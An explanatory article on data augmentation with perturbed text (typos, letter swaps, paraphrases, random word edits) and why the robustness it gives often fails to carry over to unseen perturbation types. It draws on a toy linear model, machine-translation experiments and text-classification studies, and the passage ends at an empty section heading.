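# Why training language models on perturbed text can fail against unseen perturbations

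## How training on perturbed text works and where its effect ends

Language models sometimes give a different answer when a user misspells a word or rephrases a question. One common remedy is a form of data augmentation in which developers misspell or reword existing examples by some rule, then train the model on the altered copies, either alongside the originals or in their place. This generally helps with the kinds of alteration used in training. For other kinds, the benefit carries over in some experiments but not in others, and in a few the model ends up worse than before.

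A perturbation is a deliberate or accidental change to an input text. A perturbation type is the set of changes that one rule or procedure produces, such as swapping adjacent letters. Types that occur in the training data are seen, and all others are unseen. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unaltered test inputs, and perturbed accuracy is the share on altered ones. Transfer means that training on some types improves results on an unseen type. Much of the training on perturbed text happens during fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, task-specific dataset.

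### One sentence altered six ways

Suppose a model has to decide whether the claim "The doctor treated 350 patients in March" is true, and the clinic's record gives the figure 350.

| Perturbation type | Altered claim | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Typo (neighbouring key) | The doctor treatrd 350 patients in March. | True |
| Letter swap | The doctro treated 350 patients in March. | True |
| Synonym | The physician treated 350 patients in March. | True |
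| Paraphrase | In March, 350 patients received treatment from the doctor. | True |
| Negation | The doctor did not treat 350 patients in March. | False |
| Changed number | The doctor treated 530 patients in March. | False |

The typo, swap, synonym and paraphrase are label-preserving perturbations, which leave the correct answer (the "label") unchanged. The negation and the changed number are label-flipping because they change the correct answer.

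Whether a change flips the label depends on the task. A model that sorts sentences by topic should file all six under medicine. It can also depend on the original label. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) altered the numbers in real-world claims, and the new values made true claims false but left false claims false. They also rewrote numbers without changing the value, for instance "350" as "three hundred fifty". A developer wants the model to ignore that rewriting but react to 530. These aims can conflict, because a model that has learned to ignore the form of numbers may also ignore their values. A rule meant to preserve the label may also sometimes change the correct answer, and the altered copy then enters training with a wrong label.

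### What a typo does to the input

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and does not receive the letters themselves. Common words usually have their own token, but misspelled words usually have to be split into several.

*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) shows how several tokenizers split "doctor" and "doctro". The GPT-2, GPT-4o and Llama-3.2 tokenizers all encode the correct spelling as a single token. The two GPT tokenizers split the misspelling into "doct" and "ro", and Llama's splits it into "do", "ct" and "ro". Swapping the two letters therefore replaces the input vector for "doctor" with two or three different vectors, rather than shifting it slightly.

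Different typos split the same word into different tokens. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is one token, but "youneg" splits into "you" and "neg". A model has to learn that all these token sequences stand for the same word, which *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes as having to learn a word's spelling many times over. Training on letter swaps exposes the model to the sequences that swaps produce, but not necessarily to those produced by deleting letters or hitting neighbouring keys.

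Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that across five families of tokenizer, corrupting a given share of characters changed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as dropping the same share of words. Part of that gap arises because character edits affect more words. Altering a tenth of all characters at random affects about four in ten five-letter words, while dropping a tenth of the words affects only that tenth. Each character edit also changed more tokens than each word edit. At the 10% rate, one altered character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while one deleted word changed 1.0 to 1.7.

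If tokens are the cause, a model that reads single characters should be affected less. Tao and colleagues trained such a model, CANINE, the same way as three models with ordinary tokenizers. With 10% of characters altered, CANINE kept 70% of its clean score on a sentence-similarity test, while the others kept 49% to 55%. When words were deleted instead, all four models kept 85% to 90%.

Changes in tokens only partly explain how a perturbation affects a model, though. Tao and colleagues found that a word edit moved a model's internal representation about three times as far as a character edit that changed the tokens by the same amount. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models that differed only in their tokenizers, and the one that reads raw bytes was among the three least affected by noise on average, yet slightly worse than average on English typos. An unusual segmentation also need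 not hurt performance when the spelling is intact. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-following model from Alibaba, performs well on Chinese text split into character-level tokens.

### The training objective

Training adjusts a model's parameters, written $\theta$, to make an average error small. Let $x_i$ be an original text and $y_i$ its correct answer. Let $\tilde{x}_i^{(k)}$ be the copy that perturbation type $k$ produces, with correct answer $\tilde{y}_i^{(k)}$, which equals $y_i$ if the perturbation is label-preserving. The model's output is $f_\theta(x)$, and a loss function $\ell$ measures how wrong an output is. With $n$ examples and $K$ types, the augmented objective is

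$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n(K+1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_i^{(k)}),\tilde{y}_i^{(k)}\big)\Big].$$

Aarnes and Setty minimise an average of this kind over original and altered claims, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Developers who replace the originals with perturbed copies drop the first term. Others draw a new perturbation each time an example is used, which turns the sum over copies into an expected value. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (Lin, Kaushik and colleagues, 2022) analyses this form.

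The objective has no term for any perturbation type outside the $K$ that the developer chose. Two settings of $\theta$ that give the same outputs on every original and every perturbed copy used in training have the same loss, however much their outputs differ on paraphrases. The model's behaviour on paraphrases therefore depends on factors outside the objective, such as its earlier training, its architecture and the path the optimiser took, which may or may not favour a setting that handles paraphrases well.

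Adding altered copies also reduces clean text's share of the average loss. With one altered copy per original, half the loss comes from altered text, so a parameter setting that does somewhat worse on the originals and better on the copies can lower the average. The formula scores each output against its label but doesn't compare the model's output on a text with its output on the altered copy. Some developers add a separate penalty for disagreement between the two.

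### Noise as a penalty on weights

*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) shows that training a network on inputs with a little random noise added amounts to training it on clean data with a penalty on steep responses. When the network's output is expanded around the clean input, the terms proportional to the noise average out because the noise has mean zero. The squared terms remain, and they add to the ordinary error a penalty equal to the noise variance times the squared slopes of the output with respect to each input. A further term contains second derivatives, but Bishop showed that it vanishes at the minimum to this order of approximation.

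In a linear model the slopes are the weights themselves and the calculation is exact. Let the output be $w\cdot x$, and let the noise $\xi$ have mean zero and covariance matrix $C$, which records how strongly the noise varies in each direction. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(x+\xi)-y)^2\big]=(w\cdot x-y)^2+w^{\top}Cw.$$

Bishop assumed independent noise of equal variance $\eta^2$ on every input, so the last term is $\eta^2$ times the sum of the squared weights. Statisticians call a fit with this penalty ridge regression. *Ridge Regularization* (2020) describes how fitting to many perturbed versions of each data point, all with the same response, gives an approximate ridge fit.

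Text perturbations affect some features more than others. A typo generator, for example, changes features that depend on spelling but leaves word order alone. Lin and colleagues analyze the general case for linear models, where the covariance $C$ of the augmentation determines the shape of the penalty on the weights. A weight is penalized only if the noise reaches its input, so the penalty does not limit the weights in directions where $C$ is zero.

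### Two features, one of them noisy

The smallest case in which this matters is a model that predicts the answer $y$ as $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where the features $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal $y$ in the clean data. For a film review, $x_1$ might be the evidence from the word "excellent" and $x_2$ the evidence from the phrasing around it. Units are chosen so that $y^2$ averages 1. Every pair of weights with $w_1+w_2=1$ fits the data perfectly. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is $w_1=w_2=0.5$, and gradient descent, the standard training procedure, reaches this pair when both weights start at zero.

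Now train with noise of variance $s^2$ on $x_1$ only. The expected error is

$$(w_1+w_2-1)^2+s^2w_1^2,$$

and it is zero at exactly one point, $w_1=0$ and $w_2=1$. Keeping the clean originals in the mix halves the second term, or thereabouts, and leaves the minimum where it was.

At test time, noise of variance $t^2$ on a feature adds $t^2$ times that feature's squared weight to the error. The table gives the total error for three models. The third was trained with independent noise of variance 0.5 on both features at once.

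| Training | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Error on clean inputs | Error with noise on $x_1$ | Error with noise on $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | $t^2/4$ | $t^2/4$ |
| Noise on $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $t^2$ |
| Noise on both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | $0.04+0.16t^2$ | $0.04+0.16t^2$ |

Augmentation with noise on $x_1$ eliminates the error that such noise causes. But under unseen noise on $x_2$, the augmented model's error is four times that of the original model, because the original uses both $x_1$ and $x_2$ while the augmented model relies on $x_2$ alone. A test on clean inputs would not show this difference, since both models have zero error there.

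In the same example, robustness can also transfer fully to a new type of perturbation. Suppose training only swapped letters, and the unseen perturbation deletes a letter from "excellent". This disturbs $x_1$, which the augmented model has learned to do without, so the model is immune to it. Transfer here depends on whether the unseen type disturbs the features the model has learned to do without or the ones it now depends on.

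Training on both kinds of noise prevents this failure, but it shrinks the weights to 0.4 each, and the model now makes errors on clean inputs. With noise on one feature, this third model beats the unaugmented one only when $t^2$ exceeds about 0.44.

The feature $x_2$ could be a shortcut, which is a surface cue, such as the length of the review, that gives right answers on the training data but is not what the task is about. Noise on $x_1$ moves weight onto a shortcut as readily as onto real evidence.

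### From the toy model to trained networks

Image classifiers provide the closest real counterpart. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) examined models trained on images with random pixel noise and others trained on images with small worst-case changes. Both methods improved accuracy on noisy images and many blurred ones, but lowered it on images with fog or reduced contrast. In one comparison, training on worst-case changes lowered accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%. Their explanation has the same form as the two-feature example. Pixel noise spoils fine detail, so the models came to rely on broad patches of light and colour, which fog and contrast changes disturb.

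Tao and colleagues ran a small experiment on text with BERT-base, an older language model, which they trained to place sentences of similar meaning close together. In one version, half of the matching pairs in training consisted of a sentence and a copy with altered characters. With 10% of characters altered at test time, this version kept 59% of its clean score, compared with 52% for the ordinary version, but it did slightly worse on clean text. The gain was limited to character noise. Training on a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise protected against character noise just as well and kept the model's robustness to word edits, roughly as one would expect from the third row of the table.

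Training on perturbed text does not always reduce accuracy on clean text. When Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on noisy text, its accuracy at sorting news stories rose by 13% at a noise rate of 30%, and its accuracy on clean text went from 67% to 68%.

The toy model omits many things, some of which favour transfer to unseen perturbations. A linear model can only reduce the weight of a damaged feature, but a large network can learn to repair it, for example by mapping "doctro" back to "doctor", and the repair may also work for misspellings that were not in the training data. Pretraining data also includes many typos and paraphrases. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights rather than zero, and a short run may stop well before the extreme solution.

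Real features are seldom perfect duplicates, so moving weight from one to another usually reduces clean accuracy. Bishop's general result assumes small noise, but a typo replaces whole vectors. The example covers only edits that preserve the label. Training on copies whose edits flip the label instead shifts weight toward the edited feature and away from the unedited ones.

Training can fail against a perturbation even when the training noise disturbs the same directions. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on random noise with the same average strength at each spatial frequency as fog. Accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% on the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% on the heaviest, although the covariance matrix argument predicts that this training should help. The overlap between two perturbation types evidently depends on more than which directions they disturb and how much.

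### Whether perturbation types look different inside a model

If all types of perturbation disturbed a language model in much the same way, there would be much less reason to worry about directions that training didn't cover. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between types in four GPT-2 models and two small Qwen2.5 models. They altered 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways: random characters, keyboard typos, random tokens, random words, synonyms, and shuffled tokens. They then measured how far the generated text changed, how badly the model predicted the passage, and how the internal activations moved.

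The six types of perturbation had distinguishable effects. In the smallest GPT-2 model, replacing 30% of tokens and replacing 30% of words changed the generated text almost equally (0.577 and 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the prediction error rose from 3.9 on clean text to 8.6 for tokens and 7.4 for words. Character changes and typos moved the activations furthest from their clean state, and shuffling moved them comparatively little. Part of that difference arises because misspellings change the number of tokens, so positions in the perturbed text no longer line up with those in the clean text. The effects were only partly consistent across models. At the 30% rate, random tokens raised the prediction error less in the GPT-2 models than in the Qwen models, while shuffling raised it more.

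None of these models were trained on perturbed text, so the experiment gives only indirect evidence about transfer. The distinct profiles are consistent with the idea that each perturbation type needs its own coverage, but one remedy could still work for several types.

### How researchers test for transfer

A direct test needs a grid, with training sets as rows and test perturbations as columns. Here is a small one for three types.

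| Training data | Test: letter swaps | Test: synonyms | Test: changed numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | unseen | unseen | unseen |
| Originals and swaps | seen | unseen | unseen |
| Originals, swaps and synonyms | seen | seen | unseen |
| Originals and all three types | seen | seen | seen |

Each cell would hold one model's accuracy on one type of perturbation. High scores in the "seen" cells show only that the model learned the types it was trained on. Transfer to changed numbers is the last-column score in a row that omits changed numbers from training, minus the score in the originals-only row. The bottom row indicates how much accuracy there was to gain.

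The third row is an example of leave-one-out training, in which a model trains on every type except one and is then tested on the omitted type. This shows whether training on all the other types together makes up for the missing one, while a row with a single type shows the effect of training on that type alone. Aarnes and Setty use both, along with a model trained only on originals and one trained on all six of their types. They keep altered and original claims at one to one in the mixtures, so that no model scores higher merely because it trained on a larger share of altered text.

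A good leave-one-out score may overstate how well a model handles unseen perturbations if the held-out type resembles one used in training. For example, keyboard typos are a special case of random character substitution, so a model trained on random substitution should also handle typos. Much of the result therefore depends on which types are chosen. The catalogue in *perturber* (2026), a software service that alters text for robustness tests, has 68 entries in 11 families, so a training mix of six leaves out about 60.

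Many experiments test only some combinations of training and test perturbations. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) describes 14 fine-tuned versions of each base model, one for clean data and one for each of 13 perturbed datasets. However, it tests the models trained on a single perturbation type only on clean inputs and perturbations of the same level, so it doesn't measure their transfer between levels. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) removed one type of artificial misspelling at a time from the training data, but scored the models on natural misspellings rather than on the removed type. This measures transfer from artificial errors to real ones, which is arguably what a developer cares about most, but it doesn't show how the artificial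 types relate to each other.

If every altered claim in a label-flipping column is false, a model that always answers "false" scores 100% there. The same model's scores on label-preserving copies and on unaltered true claims reveal this problem. A model could also learn a shortcut from the alteration itself. For example, Aarnes and Setty replace some numbers with rows of "#" signs and label all of those claims false, so a model can get the answer from the sign alone. The same scores do not reveal this shortcut, because no true claim in the data contains the sign. The column to check for it is one where the model has never seen the alteration.

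## Machine translation of misspelled text

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, trained one translation model on clean text and nine on misspelled text, then tested all ten on clean text and on five kinds of misspelling. Their systems are long obsolete, and large language models (LLMs) now cope with typos far better. The results are still useful because they form a nearly complete grid, showing how models trained on each kind of noise performed on the other kinds.

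### The model and the misspellings

Belinkov and Bisk translated TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. Their main model, charCNN, takes letters rather than tokens as input. It represents each letter by 25 numbers and slides 1,000 filters along each word. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the numbers for six consecutive letters at a time. The model keeps the largest result from each filter, and these 1,000 values represent the word. A recurrent network, the usual design for translation before the transformer, then produces the English sentence.

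They misspelled the source text by four artificial rules.

| Name | Rule | "noise" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | Exchange two adjacent letters, but leave the first and last in place | nosie |
| Mid | Shuffle all letters except the first and last | nisoe |
| Rand | Shuffle all letters | iones |
| Key | Replace one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard | noide |

The rules are harsh. Rand and Key apply to every word, and Swap and Mid to every word of at least four letters.

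The fifth kind, Nat, consists of real human errors. Belinkov and Bisk collected them from Wikipedia edits for French, from Wikipedia edits and language learners' writing for German, and from essays by non-native speakers for Czech. They put the errors in a lookup table and replaced every word that had an entry with one of its recorded misspellings, which changed about 40% of the words in French.

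A misspelled version of the training set replaced the clean one, so a model trained on Key, for example, saw hardly any correctly spelled French. The training and test versions of Nat used the same lookup table. A model trained on Nat had therefore already seen many of the exact misspellings in its test, which somewhat inflates its score on natural errors.

### The French results

The scores are in BLEU, which measures how many words and short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference translation. BLEU runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

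| Training text | Clean | Swap | Mid | Rand | Key | Nat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.54 | 10.52 | 9.71 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Swap | 39.01 | 42.56 | 33.64 | 2.72 | 4.85 | 16.43 |
| Mid | 42.46 | 42.19 | 42.17 | 3.36 | 6.20 | 18.22 |
| Rand | 39.53 | 39.46 | 39.13 | 39.73 | 3.11 | 16.63 |
| Key | 38.49 | 10.56 | 8.69 | 1.08 | 38.88 | 16.86 |
| Nat | 28.77 | 12.45 | 8.39 | 1.03 | 6.61 | 36.00 |
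| Rand + Key | 39.23 | 38.85 | 38.89 | 39.13 | 38.22 | 18.71 |
| Rand + Nat | 36.86 | 38.95 | 38.44 | 38.63 | 6.67 | 33.89 |
| Key + Nat | 38.47 | 17.33 | 10.54 | 1.52 | 38.62 | 34.66 |
| Key + Nat + Rand | 36.97 | 36.92 | 36.65 | 36.64 | 35.25 | 31.77 |

The model trained on clean text lost 59% of its score on natural errors and 96% on fully shuffled words. Training on one kind of misspelling recovered almost all of the score lost to that kind, but it helped very little with other kinds, except among the scrambling rules.

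Models trained on one kind of misspelling often did worse on another kind than models trained on clean text. On keyboard typos, the French model trained on clean text scored 8.26, and every French model trained only on other misspellings scored lower, down to 3.11 for the one trained on Rand. The same was true of the German and Czech models, making fifteen in all.

If the three scrambling rules count as one family, the three rows that pair two kinds of noise form a small leave-one-out experiment. Training on two families did not make up for leaving out the third. Training on Rand and Key raised the score on natural errors only from 17.42 to 18.71. Training on Rand and Nat lowered the score on Key from 8.26 to 6.67, and training on Key and Nat left Rand at 1.52, about where it started. The closest result to an exception is that training on Key and Nat raised Swap from 10.52 to 17.33, perhaps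 because some natural errors are swapped letters.

Training on Rand, the most severe kind of scrambling, transferred almost completely to the milder kinds, Swap and Mid. The model scored 39.46 on Swap and 39.13 on Mid, nearly the same as on Rand itself. Every result of Swap or Mid is also a possible result of Rand, so the milder misspellings were hardly new to this model. But the models trained on Swap and Mid scored only 2.72 and 3.36 on Rand. Belinkov and Bisk summarised this as severe noise covering mild noise but not the reverse, which is slightly too strong, because training on Swap raised the score on Mid from 9.71 to 33.64. Swap and Mid both leave the first and last letters in place, and transfer failed only when the test moved those letters too.

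A model trained on a mix of all three families, with one kind drawn at random for each sentence, handled all five kinds of misspelling. It scored between 31.77 and 36.92 on them, 3 to 6 points below the models that specialised in each. On clean text it scored 36.97, 5.6 points below the clean-trained model.

Accuracy on clean text fell most, to 28.77, in the model trained only on natural errors, even though 60% of its training words were spelled correctly. This is probably because the lookup procedure replaced every occurrence of any word that had an entry, so the model rarely or never saw the correct spelling of those words, many of them common. The keyboard rule altered every word, but in a different random place each time, and the model could apparently infer the correct spelling from the variants.

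### What the filters learned

Belinkov and Bisk looked for an explanation in the weights of the filters. If a filter gives the same weight to all six of its positions, its output is a sum, so the order of the letters inside the window does not affect it, whereas a filter with varying weights responds to particular sequences. They measured how much the weights varied across the six positions and averaged this over the 1,000 filters.

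The weights varied least, with variance close to zero, in the models trained on Rand. Those models had learned to ignore letter order. The weights varied much more in models trained on Key or Nat, which introduce new letter sequences worth recognising. Models trained on the three-way mixture fell in between.

This fits the negative transfer from Rand to Key. A model that ignores letter order depends entirely on which letters a word contains, and a keyboard typo changes those letters. As in the two-feature example, training noise on one feature makes the model rely on the other.

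For the mixture, Belinkov and Bisk suggested that different filters specialise in different kinds of noise. Their measurement cannot show whether this is true, because an intermediate average could come from some filters with even weights and others with uneven ones, or from 1,000 filters that are all moderately uneven.

A simpler model, meanChar, ignores letter order by representing each word as the average of its letter vectors, so a scrambled word has the same representation as the original. Trained on clean French, it scored 34.26 on both clean and scrambled text, about 8 points below charCNN on clean text but far above it on scrambled text. On keyboard typos it scored 4.27, roughly half of charCNN's 8.26, which again suggests that ignoring letter order makes a model especially sensitive to wrong letters.

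The erratic scores of meanChar look more like the result of unstable training than of a model too simple to learn three kinds of noise at once. In French, training on the three-way mixture gave it only 3.10 on scrambled text, 3.28 on keyboard typos and 2.76 on natural errors. But even with two kinds of noise, Rand and Key, it scored only 13.60 on scrambled text, against 31.88 after training on Key alone. Since meanChar cannot distinguish scrambled words from clean ones, adding Rand amounts to adding clean text, which should have made training easier. In German, training on the pair gave the better score, 26.59 against 10.04 for Key alone.

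### Why artificial errors did not prepare the model for real ones

None of the models trained only on artificial noise did well on natural errors. To find out why, Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the German errors by hand. They classed 34% as phonetic, meaning the writer spelled a word as it sounds, as in "Tud" for "Tut". Another 32% omitted a letter, as in "erfaren" for "erfahren". The rest included wrong verb forms, swapped letters and inserted letters. The four rules that generated the artificial noise only move or replace letters, so they never produce omissions and produce phonetic spellings only by chance.

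Karpukhin and colleagues tested the obvious remedy in 2019 on the same TED talks, with natural errors from largely the same collections. During training, they left each word unchanged 60% of the time and otherwise deleted a letter, inserted one, substituted one or swapped two, each 10% of the time. They generated new noise on every pass through the data. They used a transformer with a letter-based encoder similar to charCNN.

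This time artificial noise helped. With natural errors at the maximum rate, BLEU rose from 12.49 to 23.34 in German, from 11.48 to 19.43 in French and from 16.64 to 18.91 in Czech. These gains recovered about half of the loss in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. On clean text the scores changed by less than one point.

At lower error rates, there was much less lost translation quality to recover. Training on noise gained 0.22 BLEU points when 2.4% of German words had errors, and lost 0.12 when 1.6% of Czech words did. Real text is often closer to these rates than to the maximum. Training on noise also made no clear difference on Reddit posts, where BLEU rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French into English and fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English into French. Karpukhin and colleagues pointed out that these posts contain few misspellings and differ from edited text mainly in vocabulary, style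 and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique".

To see which rules were responsible, they trained German models on each rule alone and on all rules but one. The scores below are for natural errors at the maximum rate. For comparison, the model trained without noise scored 12.49, and the one trained with all four rules scored 23.34.

| Rule | Trained on this rule only | Trained on the other three |
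|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.39 | 14.96 |
| Insertion | 15.00 | 18.81 |
| Substitution | 11.99 | 20.23 |
| Swap | 14.04 | 23.07 |

Deletion mattered most by far. A model trained on deletion alone did better than one trained on the three other rules together, and without deletion the mixture gained only 2.5 points. Adding swaps to the other rules made little difference. Substitution slightly hurt performance on its own, yet removing it from the mixture lowered the score by 3.1 points. How much a perturbation type helps evidently depends on what else is in the mixture, though part of the effect may be due to the amount of perturbation, since the full mixture altered four times as many words as any single rule.

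Karpukhin and colleagues conjectured that deletions and insertions work because they change the distances between letters, which forces the filters to tolerate unexpected shifts. That would be true transfer to unseen errors. A simpler explanation is that deletion imitates many of the natural errors, so those errors were only partly unseen. A third of the errors in Belinkov and Bisk's German sample were omissions, and some they classed as phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem" and "gekrigt" for "gekriegt", also lack just one letter. The results support both explanations, and separating them would require a test on natural errors with all omissions removed.

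Besides using different rules from Belinkov and Bisk, Karpukhin and colleagues left most words intact, varied the noise and used a newer architecture. Still, their small gain from training without deletion is close to the 1.6 points that Belinkov and Bisk's German model gained on natural errors after training on Rand and Key noise, which suggests that the choice of rules explains much of the disagreement.

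A natural next step was to copy the statistics of real errors. In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) used corrected essays and web discussions to estimate how often writers of Czech drop accents, misspell words, misplace commas and make other errors. They generated training noise at those rates. Their test set was 2,223 sentences that users had typed into a translation website, each with a hand-corrected version. Training on a mixture of clean and noisy text raised BLEU on the raw sentences from 43.3 to 47.0, closing about half of the gap to the corrected versions. On the corrected sentences, the score fell slightly, from 50.9 to 50.5. Running a separate grammar corrector before an ordinary translation model raised the score on the raw sentences only to 44.1.

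The training noise was based on errors made by different writers from those in the test, so the benefit carried over from one population to another. But Náplava and colleagues did not train a comparison model on random noise for this test, so the result doesn't show how much the realism of the noise contributed.

### From typos to rewording and back

Bremerman, Ren and May (2022), in *Machine Translation Robustness to Natural Asemantic Variation*, asked whether training on typos also helps a model handle rewording. They studied changes to the source sentence that should leave its English translation the same, such as using a different Japanese pronoun for "me". For example, M2M-100, a translation model covering 100 languages, correctly translated a Portuguese request with the common phrase for "please", but translated the rarer "por obséquio" as "For obsession".

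Their material came from Duolingo, a language-learning company that had collected hundreds of acceptable versions of each sentence from its users. They fine-tuned M2M-100 on one common version per sentence, on ten human versions, or on ten artificial variants of the common one. For Hungarian and Portuguese, the artificial variants contained random changes to letters and capitalization. They tested the models on all the human versions of new sentences, and the scores are again in BLEU.

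| Fine-tuning data | Hungarian | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3 | 49.5 |
| One common version | 52.7 | 51.2 |
| Typo variants of that version | 51.3 | 52.8 |
| Ten human versions | 65.9 | 67.3 |

Bremerman and colleagues concluded that artificial perturbations help somewhat, which is true relative to the untuned model. The second row is a fairer baseline, because any fine-tuning on these sentences also adapts the model to Duolingo's short, simple style. Compared with that baseline, fine-tuning on typos lowered the score by 1.4 points in Hungarian and raised it by 1.6 in Portuguese. On average, fine-tuning on typos barely helped the model handle rewording.

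Models fine-tuned on human rewordings did slightly better than the untuned model on sentences with artificial typos. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the style of the text. On Japanese Reddit posts, the models fine-tuned on rewordings did worse than the untuned model.

Fine-tuning transferred better between languages than between kinds of change. Fine-tuning on another language's human rewordings raised the score on reworded Korean from 45.5 to 64.0, compared with 59.4 for fine-tuning on common versions only. On reworded Vietnamese, it raised the score from 56.6 to 68.1, compared with 64.5 for common versions only. The fine-tuning data included the same sort of variation but no Korean or Vietnamese.

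### Large language models

The problem these researchers set out to solve has since become smaller, mostly without their solution. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, compared OPUS, a family of small models each trained for a single language pair, with three larger systems. None of the open models had been trained specifically to handle noise. For English into French, all four systems scored between 87.7 and 88.9 on clean text on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. Peters and Martins then swapped letters in a growing share of words and estimated how many points each system would lose if every word contained a swap. The estimated loss was 71 points for OPUS, 22 for the multilingual model NLLB, 19 for the LLM Tower and 4 for GPT-3.5.

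Model size alone does not explain this. M2M-100 with 1.2 billion parameters was nearly as fragile as OPUS, while an NLLB model of about the same size was almost as robust as a larger one. Peters and Martins did not determine the cause, and they did not test one plausible candidate, exposure to misspellings during training. They also considered it an open question whether training on artificial errors helps with natural ones, since earlier studies had contradictory results.

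More recent models still lose quality when the noise is heavy. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, found this in 18 open models. For one of them, a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, they compared translation scores on text with random letter edits, simulated slips based on the keyboard and typing habits, and real edits from Wikipedia. With errors in 10% of words, the scores were almost identical, at 35.5 for random edits, 35.4 for simulated slips and 35.2 for real edits. At 70%, they were 24.2, 29.7 and 22.5. Scores fell least with the simulated slips, which human judges had mostly found more natural than random edits, and most with the real edits. This does not quite show that real typos are harder, because the Wikipedia collection also includes edits that replace a word with one that has a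 different meaning.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* suggests that typos in training data now do little harm to accuracy on clean text. In this 2026 study, three language models were fine-tuned to translate English into French on data with misspelled source sentences, at corruption ratios of 20% to 40%. On clean test sentences, Llama-2-7B scored 51.95 BLEU after clean fine-tuning and between 51.7 and 53.1 after noisy fine-tuning. Qwen2-0.5B scored 44.8 after clean fine-tuning and between 44.5 and 45.4 after noisy fine-tuning. The typos affected only about one word in ten, far fewer than in 2017. The models were not tested on misspelled input, so these figures do not measure transfer to unseen perturbations.

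The closest recent counterpart to the experiments of 2017 and 2019 concerns dialects. In *DialUp!*, Bafna, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned M2M-100 and the LLM Aya-23 to translate a widely spoken language such as Italian, Hindi or Turkish into English. They then tested the models on related languages and dialects absent from the fine-tuning data, such as Sicilian. One version of the fine-tuning text contained random changes to letters and words. Another imitated how dialects diverge by replacing sounds with similar ones and altering word endings and function words, so that the Italian "accetta con" became "acceddu gen".

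Over the languages that the models had translated poorly to begin with, the average gains in BLEU were as follows.

| Fine-tuning text | M2M-100 | Aya-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Random changes | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Imitated dialects | +4.1 | +3.2 |

Fine-tuning on randomly changed text worked no better than ordinary fine-tuning, but fine-tuning on imitated dialects improved translation of real dialects that were absent from the fine-tuning data. The gain was largest where the imitation was closest. M2M-100 improved by 11.5 points for Romance languages but by only 1.0 for Arabic varieties. Bafna and colleagues attributed the weak Arabic result partly to the writing system, which often does not show differences in pronunciation. Written Arabic varieties differ more in vocabulary and sentence structure, and the artificial dialects barely changed vocabulary and left sentence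 structure unchanged.

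## Random word edits in text classification

A misspelled French sentence still has the same English translation, so the noise in the translation experiments seldom made a training example wrong. Editing whole words is riskier because the edited copies of training examples keep their original labels even when an edit changes the correct label.

### Four edits and one "not"

*EDA* (Wei and Zou, 2019) introduced easy data augmentation, a recipe of four random word edits for text classification, in which a model sorts texts into categories such as positive and negative reviews. Each altered copy of a text receives one of the four edits, and the recommended settings change 5% to 10% of the words. Here is what the edits can do to the negative review "The film was not funny, just long."

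| Edit | Altered copy | Label it keeps | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (remove each word with a small probability) | The film was funny, just long. | Negative | Positive |
| Swap (exchange two words) | The film was just funny, not long. | Negative | Positive |
| Insertion (add a synonym of some word at a random place) | The amusing film was not funny, just long. | Negative | Unclear |
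| Synonym replacement | The movie was not funny, just long. | Negative | Negative |

Synonym replacement skips very common words, which usually include "not", but deletion and swapping can affect any word. At a rate of 10%, deletion removes "not" from a tenth of the copies it produces. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (2021) uses a similar film review to explain why EDA sometimes lowers accuracy.

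Wei and Zou thought that the original label still fits most texts after random word edits. To test this, they trained a network on unaltered texts, then plotted its internal representations of original texts and their edited copies. The copies lay close to their originals. This is weak evidence, because a network that largely ignores "not" would also place "funny" and "not funny" close together, even though their labels differ.

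### How many labels end up wrong

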